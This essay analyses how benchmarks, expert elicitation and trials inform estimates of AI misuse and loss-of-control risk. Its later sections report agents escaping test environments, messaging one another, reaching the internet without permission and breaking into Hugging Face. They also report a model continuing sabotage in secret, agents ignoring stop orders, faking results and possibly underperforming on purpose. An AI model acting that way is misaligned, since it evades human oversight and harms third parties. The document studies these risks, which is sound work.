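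For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They first do this alone, then discuss their reasons with experienced forecasters moderating, and then estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible harm.

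*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark built on 40 real software flaws. Covering every scenario was too much work for human experts. For ransomware attacks on small companies alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take on that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

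In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could do everything in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others it came mainly from more successful or more damaging attacks.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease arose because they often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the baseline, which cut off rare, very large values. In a hypothetical case where the damage is $1 million with 99% probability and $1 billion with 1% probability, the average is about $11 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare case gets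 $1 million, and the model counts the difference as an effect of AI.

On the one scenario that both humans and the simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates differed by 6% or less on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The list of factors is more useful because it shows where people disagree.

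### How to check the estimates

All these estimates rely on expert judgement, because no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to changes in the factors. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where it lacks accident data, but its experts know the machines they are assessing. Experts estimating AI misuse have to imagine what criminals would do with AI systems that do not exist yet.

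SaferAI did test one expert who reviewed its baseline figures. It secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests he could recognise false figures about attacks without AI, where he had experience to draw on, but it does not show that he could predict how AI would change those figures.

A better check would be to publish predictions before a controlled trial in which some people have AI and others do not. The models' predictions can also be compared with real attacks. One model implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can complete every BountyBench task, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage but losses stayed level, that would be strong evidence against the model. But AI abilities and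 attack rates are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to a change in the other.

Expected harm also depends on who has access to the AI system. SaferAI assumes that every attacker can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, although companies restrict those abilities. If only a quarter of the groups in the invented example got the AI help that doubles their success rate, the expected harm would be $125 million instead of $200 million. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench. But Anthropic gave that model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A year with little ransomware would therefore not refute the experts who expected such a system to have a large effect.

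The models also leave out improvements in defence, and they measure harm in dollars. The experts estimate average losses, and SaferAI recommends modelling rare disasters separately. The results therefore describe the cost of cybercrime and espionage. A large increase in that cost would not by itself make mass death much more likely.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are closer to the catastrophic end of misuse. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench are among the best-known tests of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, to examine whether models that score well on such tests help novices in a real laboratory.

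The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked without human help on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

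Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated success in both groups, and the large advantage they expected from AI did not appear.

With only nine successes in total, though, the trial can't rule out the relative effect they predicted. Their figures imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. By a rough calculation, the chance that only four of the nine successes come from the AI group is about 24% if AI makes no difference, and about 8% if it multiplies the success rate by 2.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3 in favour of no effect, and someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely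 should now give the larger effect a probability of about 24%.

The results for the separate tasks provide more data and are more favorable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. The most likely interpretation of these results is that AI provided a modest benefit.

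Applying that 1.4 at every step of a risk model would be a mistake. Three steps with a gain of 1.42 each would multiply the overall success rate by 2.9, but the same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. The gains overlap if, for example, the people who succeed at one task are also the most likely to succeed at the next. The probabilities in a risk model therefore have to be conditional on success in the earlier steps.

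Several things may explain why models with high test scores helped participants so little. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the molecular cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can't convey. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test for this effect.

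The trial is strong evidence against inferring large uplift for novices directly from benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about the danger today. The participants used mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial also did not test people with laboratory training, who could better judge a model's answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

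In other respects, the trial's tasks were easier than an attacker's would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work in which Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, considers how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. By a rough calculation, the trial's interval for the change in the completion rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. A rise of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for those models, even on these easier tasks.

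### Simulated networks and real software

In cybersecurity, testers can safely run something closer to a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. An AI agent receives a goal and has to carry out the entire attack on its own. A range therefore measures the combined success rate of many steps, whereas the SaferAI experts had to estimate the success rate of each step separately.

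Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's two ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it in 10 attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. CyScenarioBench, a similar test from the security company Irregular, also requires complete operations. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on that test, its successor Mythos 5 in 36.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

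These figures can't be used directly as p in the risk formula. They show what an AI system achieves alone on a particular simulated network, whereas a risk model compares what attackers achieve with and without AI. A skilled group might gain little from a system that succeeds 30% of the time, while an amateur with no chance of succeeding alone might gain a great deal. Real companies also have staff and software that watch for intruders, which a simulated network lacks unless its designers include them.

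Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Newer benchmarks showed a clear gap between the two models. Some people had called the concern about Mythos Preview exaggerated because GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests, but Epoch AI found that several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or nearly saturated benchmarks.

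That gap is in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measures it. Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded. In April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above that average.

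Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget, so the increase isn't clear evidence of a new ability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

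Defenders recorded all the flaws in that count and could fix them. The same ability can raise or lower the success rate of attacks, depending on who uses it first and how quickly software companies release fixes. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. No benchmark of hacking ability measures how fast companies can fix flaws.

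### How developers set thresholds

Companies mostly don't use risk models of this kind. Their safety frameworks define capability levels and the precautions that apply when a model reaches each one. Murray and colleagues object that without estimating the risk, a company can't tell how much its precautions reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon, and CB-2 if it could significantly help capable teams make novel weapons with the potential for far greater damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The trial with novices can't show whether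 that judgement was right, because CB-2 is about capable teams.

For cybersecurity, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework applies its highest level, Critical, to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

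"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "the model has reached this level" and needs different evidence. As Planned Obsolescence observed before 2025, tests of biological knowledge are one-sided in the same way as Anthropic's tests of AI research. If elicitation is good, failing the test suggests that a model is safe, but passing it does not show that the model is dangerous.

Likelihood ratios show why passing a knowledge test can be weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than failing it is that the model is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time and a harmless one passes it 60% of the time. If the initial probability that the model is dangerous is 20%, a fail lowers it to 3%, but a pass raises it only to 28%.

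Showing that a danger is real takes a test that harmless models rarely pass. Planned Obsolescence proposed a trial in which non-experts would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a simple laboratory, and only half would have AI. If a dangerous model would produce a clear effect in such a trial half the time, and a harmless one 2% of the time, a clear effect would raise the 20% estimate to 86%. Finding no clear effect would lower it only to 11%, so this trial would be much worse than the knowledge test at ruling danger out.

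A company does not need proof of danger to justify precautions. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause damage worth 20 times what the safeguards cost, and the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. So when a company announces that it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, this does not imply that the model probably has.

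The position of a threshold is also partly arbitrary. In one OpenAI study of biological risk, experts graded participants' written answers, and the researchers treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. Planned Obsolescence reports that they acknowledged choosing that number fairly arbitrarily. It also asks whether a 5% success rate among novices would be alarming enough to justify drastic action. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With a threshold based on the success rate alone, evaluators would have attributed to AI what people could do with an internet connection, so the threshold has to be based on the difference that AI makes.

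Measuring that difference is slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last laboratory session. Developers have to decide on a release within weeks, so they will usually have to rely on benchmark scores and expert judgement.

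## Whether safety benchmarks measure the risk of losing control

Tests for misuse measure how much an AI system would help a person who wants to do harm. In a loss of control, the system itself acts against human intent. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI systems, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside set limits and humans cannot reliably change their behaviour through oversight, correction or shutdown. A single unauthorised action in a test does not meet this definition.

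The risk therefore depends on a system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its ability. A system is no danger in this respect if it could switch off its monitoring but never tries, or if it tries but always fails. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which draws on theories of crime, adds a third factor, whether the system can keep up the behaviour despite human monitoring.

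### Ability and propensity

If each factor is a probability given the ones before it, the risk is their product:

risk = P(harmful tendency) × P(able to act on it) × P(monitoring fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three values for one model are 4%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to a risk of 0.2%. Its successor is half as likely to have the harmful tendency but four times as likely to be able to act on it. If the third value stays the same, the risk doubles to 0.4%, even though a test of propensity would correctly show an improvement.

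In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures", but rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a careless novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that climbers choose to take the risk, whereas the public is more like the passengers on a plane. The objection is fair, but a better-aligned model can still pose more risk overall if its tasks are more dangerous.

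Measuring what a system tends to do, or its propensities, requires different tests from measuring what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system will take the first option and a reckless one the third, even if both can calculate the averages. The paper measured four propensities, including risk aversion and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about, and found that they predict differences in performance between systems of similar ability.

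### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything other than general capability. It took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

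They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
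|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals | −31% |
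| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. That fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. For example, they included GPQA because its creators designed it for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, though most people use it as a science test.

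WMDP scores have a correlation of −88% with capability, which makes them as predictable from capability as a correlation of 88% would. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from "safetywashing", their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, because a company can't raise its score by building a more capable model. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge, which is an ability, so it provides little evidence about how a model tends to behave.

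Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, from benchmarks of behaviour, such as MACHIAVELLI, since a model can know that lying is wrong and still lie. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark, because small choices can greatly change the results. For example, they compared two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers directly, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20% correlation.

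### Later studies

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. They partly confirmed the earlier result, finding that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks under the same label. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

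They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the label did. A good score on one benchmark therefore can't stand for safety in general. The benchmarks may still be sound, since "safety" covers many things that need not go together. For instance, models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

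Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which are closer to the situations people worry about. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a score of

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

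With π = 0.527, this is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results. All five still distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks ability rather than because it tends to behave safely. The model rated safest of the 18 tested was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that gets about 30% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. It also came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

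It is unclear how capability relates to the behaviour closest to loss of control. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.44 with scores on a knowledge test, which would mean that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when they added newer models. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and the most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less prone to it.

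These results limit the safetywashing criticism more than they refute it. The criticism applies well to tests of knowledge, where the correlations of around 80% are too strong to be chance. But with 26 models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 39% or below −39% about 5% of the time, so the weaker correlations in the table could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues saw this happen with an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, which had a correlation of −64% with seven models but 2% with 18.

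### What a high correlation means

Safety scores that rise with capability can still measure something important. A model that makes fewer factual errors will cause fewer accidents, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues add that such a property will probably keep improving as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good working on other problems.

TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability, so anyone who knows how capable a model is can largely predict its score, and the score isn't separate evidence. Greater capability also increases the harm a model could do, so TruthfulQA scores can rise while overall risk rises too.

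A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability may still measure something else. With a correlation of 80%, capability accounts for 64% of the variation in the safety ranking (0.8²), and the other 36% may reflect real differences in safety or just noise. A better use of such a benchmark is to test one model before and after a safety intervention. If capability stays the same and the safety score rises, the intervention probably caused the rise. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to use benchmarks only in this way would last, because developers have ignored similar rules before.

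A low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would measure nothing, and its scores would have no correlation with capability.

### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Even a test that measures propensity correctly may miss behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tests is

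1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 1%

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses will appear about ten times in a million uses, but testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. After 1,000 tests without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow nearly 3,000 failures in a million uses.

A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against a danger this rare. A model with the dangerous behaviour passes 99% of the time, and a model without it always passes. If the initial estimate of the probability that a model has the behaviour is 20%, a pass lowers it to 19.8%.

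*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces the behaviour, rather than recording whether it did. If one query in 1,000 triggers the behaviour 1% of the time and the others never do, the average rate is one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that can trigger the behaviour, but running each query once will almost always fail to produce it.

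They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

highest score among n queries ≈ c + d × log n

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 queries triggers the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 triggers it once in 10,000. The line then predicts about once in 460 attempts for the worst of 10,000 queries and once in 60 for the worst of 100,000, which is far more often than for any query in the test.

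In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. The forecasting method also worked for power-seeking actions. Because it uses only ten of the test queries, its results are sensitive to which queries are chosen. Across all tests of the worst query, its forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

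The more serious limit is its assumption that test queries resemble those in real use. Loss of control may depend on circumstances that testers can't reproduce, such as access to a company's real computers or a real chance of avoiding shutdown. Testers can't learn how a system would behave in those circumstances by running more ordinary queries. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This adds to Barnett and Thiergart's worry that an autonomous system may underperform on purpose.

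*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the existing tests and rates the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios as weak. It attributes the weak evidence to immature testing and warns against concluding from it that the risk is low.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at leading companies took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. Earlier assessments can be checked against these incidents, but only on what each assessment claimed.

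Two assessments came out before the most serious incident. Anthropic's April rating concerned significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not claim that the model would never break rules, and had already reported that an early internal version escaped a restricted environment and posted its method on public websites. Anthropic also wrote that its own methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

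The other assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR did not rate the risk as low, but it also did not predict that agents would attack another company.

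According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in one of the company's training runs had started leaving messages for one another by 12 May and had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. Between 10 and 13 July, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its agents to the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. In a summary of that investigation, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

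The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Dangerous behaviour can thus arise when an agent persists at an assigned task, even if it has no long-term plan to escape human control. OpenAI also found that attempts to get around restrictions became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model.

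The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's rating, which concerned a different company's model and more serious harm. It fits METR's conclusion better, though METR had assessed agents in use before the OpenAI training runs began in May. The incident doesn't meet *SysAdmin*'s definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. The agents also had reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

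But the incident is strong evidence about monitoring. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, and agents had regained internet access by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings like this. In the three-factor formula, the chance that monitoring fails depends on the company as well as the model, so a benchmark run on the model alone can't measure it.

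Cotra, one of the three investigators, found the attack surprising despite METR's earlier conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get, though she stresses that this is her personal view.

### What safety tests can establish

Testing propensity is useful because one observed failure proves that a system will behave that way under some conditions, just as one success proves that it can do a task. People can start fixing the problem without knowing its exact rate. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk and found that models working as agents tended to pursue their goal even when humans ordered them to stop. This result deserves attention even if the tasks were artificial, because whether people can stop a system is central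 to the definition of loss of control.

Scores on some tests of specific behaviour are also correlated. Wang and colleagues found that models which completed fewer of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge, though the margin of error was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so they support claims about whether a system obeys malicious users but not about what it does on its own initiative.

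Repeated tests can show changes from one model to the next, even when nobody knows how the score relates to real use. Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version that DeepSeek had optimised for long reasoning, and found the optimised version less safe on several measures. They interpret this as a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but the comparison is informative because both models have the same architecture.

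A single score for "sabotage" would have hidden one of the results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the model did not sabotage research tasks spontaneously. When the institute gave it records in which an AI had already taken steps towards sabotage, the model continued the sabotage about twice as often as its predecessors, mostly in secret.

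Comparing two models' failure rates requires enough failures to rule out chance. If an old model fails 2% of the time and a new one fails 1%, 1,000 tests of each will produce about 20 and 10 failures, a difference that chance could explain. With 10,000 tests each, the counts will be about 200 and 100, which is a clear improvement. For behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses, no affordable test can show whether the rate has halved. Even if it has, the new model will produce five times as many failures if people use it ten times as much.

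Testing before release also misses behaviour that emerges later. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that companies should keep testing models before release but rely more on gradual deployment and continuous monitoring.

Such monitoring could estimate how often rare behaviour occurs, which small tests can't. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The problem is not confined to one company, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents ran and how many incidents nobody noticed. METR wants companies to track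 incidents systematically and to let outside investigators run the models and examine their training data.

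## How far benchmark results can move an estimate of overall risk

Someone who wants a single figure for catastrophic risk has to combine what AI can do with how people and AI systems will use that ability, and how well everyone else is protected. A simple version multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(dangerous ability arrives) × P(misuse or misalignment) × P(defences fail)

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the risk is 3%.

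If a benchmark result raises the first value, the probability that the ability will arrive, to 0.9, the overall risk rises to 5.4%. Certainty that it will arrive raises the risk to 6%, so evidence about ability can at most double the estimate if the other two values stay the same. This limit depends on the starting point. If someone first put the probability of arrival at 5%, their risk estimate could rise twentyfold, from 0.3% to 6%, but if they put it at 90%, their estimate could rise by only 11%. High scores should therefore matter most to people who doubted that AI would develop the ability.

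Evidence about the other factors could change the estimate more. If a series of incidents raised the estimated chance that defences fail from 0.3 to 0.9, the estimated risk would triple to 9%.

Catastrophe could also come by more than one route. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject any universal formula that multiplies ability, autonomy and access, because the importance of each varies by route. A person can do serious harm with a system that has little autonomy, and humans could gradually lose their influence by delegating decisions, without any disaster triggering the loss. If routes that don't need the tested ability add another 3 percentage points to the risk in the example, certainty about the ability raises the total from about 6% to 9%, an increase of about half rather than a doubling.

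The three values are very uncertain too. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the 0.3 in the example stands for a 70% chance that defences fail only 1% of the time and a 30% chance that they fail 98% of the time. The risk is then either 0.1% or 9.8%, and 3% is the average. That average is still the right number for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking. But the most useful evidence would show which kind of defences people have, and a test of AI's abilities can't provide it.

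### When the factors depend on one another

The limit of doubling no longer holds if a benchmark result changes the other factors as well. Suppose defences fail half the time if the dangerous ability arrives early, because nobody has had time to prepare, but only 20% of the time if it arrives late. If one-third of the chance of arrival is for an early one, the average is 0.3, as before. Now a run of high scores raises the chance of arrival to 0.9 and makes an early arrival twice as likely as a late one. Defences then fail 40% of the time on average, and the risk is

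0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 7.2%

If an early arrival were certain, the risk would be 10%, more than three times the original estimate.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this race as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, which widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than control. They don't quantify the gap because neither side has an agreed unit, and they note that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety.

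Alarming results can also lower the risk by prompting people to act. If the high scores led governments and companies to cut the chance that defences fail from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk would be 2.7%, slightly below where it started. A few forecasters seem to have reasoned in a similar way in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that six people who were worried about AI lowered their estimates during a two-month project. Three of them attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

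### What would change forecasters' minds

In that project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about extinction. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

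A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. For each event they gave its probability and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated what the estimate had to be if it didn't. An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to

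information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is a measure of uncertainty. Here p is the present estimate, q is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates if it does or doesn't happen. Dividing by H(p) gives the result as a share of what a person would learn from a crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe happens. In one of their examples, a woman's estimate of 20% would rise to 28% if an event with a probability of 35% occurred, and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. This event is worth about 2% of the crystal ball.

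By the same measure, a test that was equally likely to raise the first factor in the 3% example to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1 would be worth about 8%. Knowing for certain whether the dangerous ability will arrive would be worth only 16%, because most of the uncertainty is about what happens afterwards.

The table gives the typical participant's values for some of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
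|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Superforecasters raise their estimate to at least 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| AI reaches a milestone in robotics | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% |
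| AI alone writes published review articles and popular apps | 0.00% | 0.00% |

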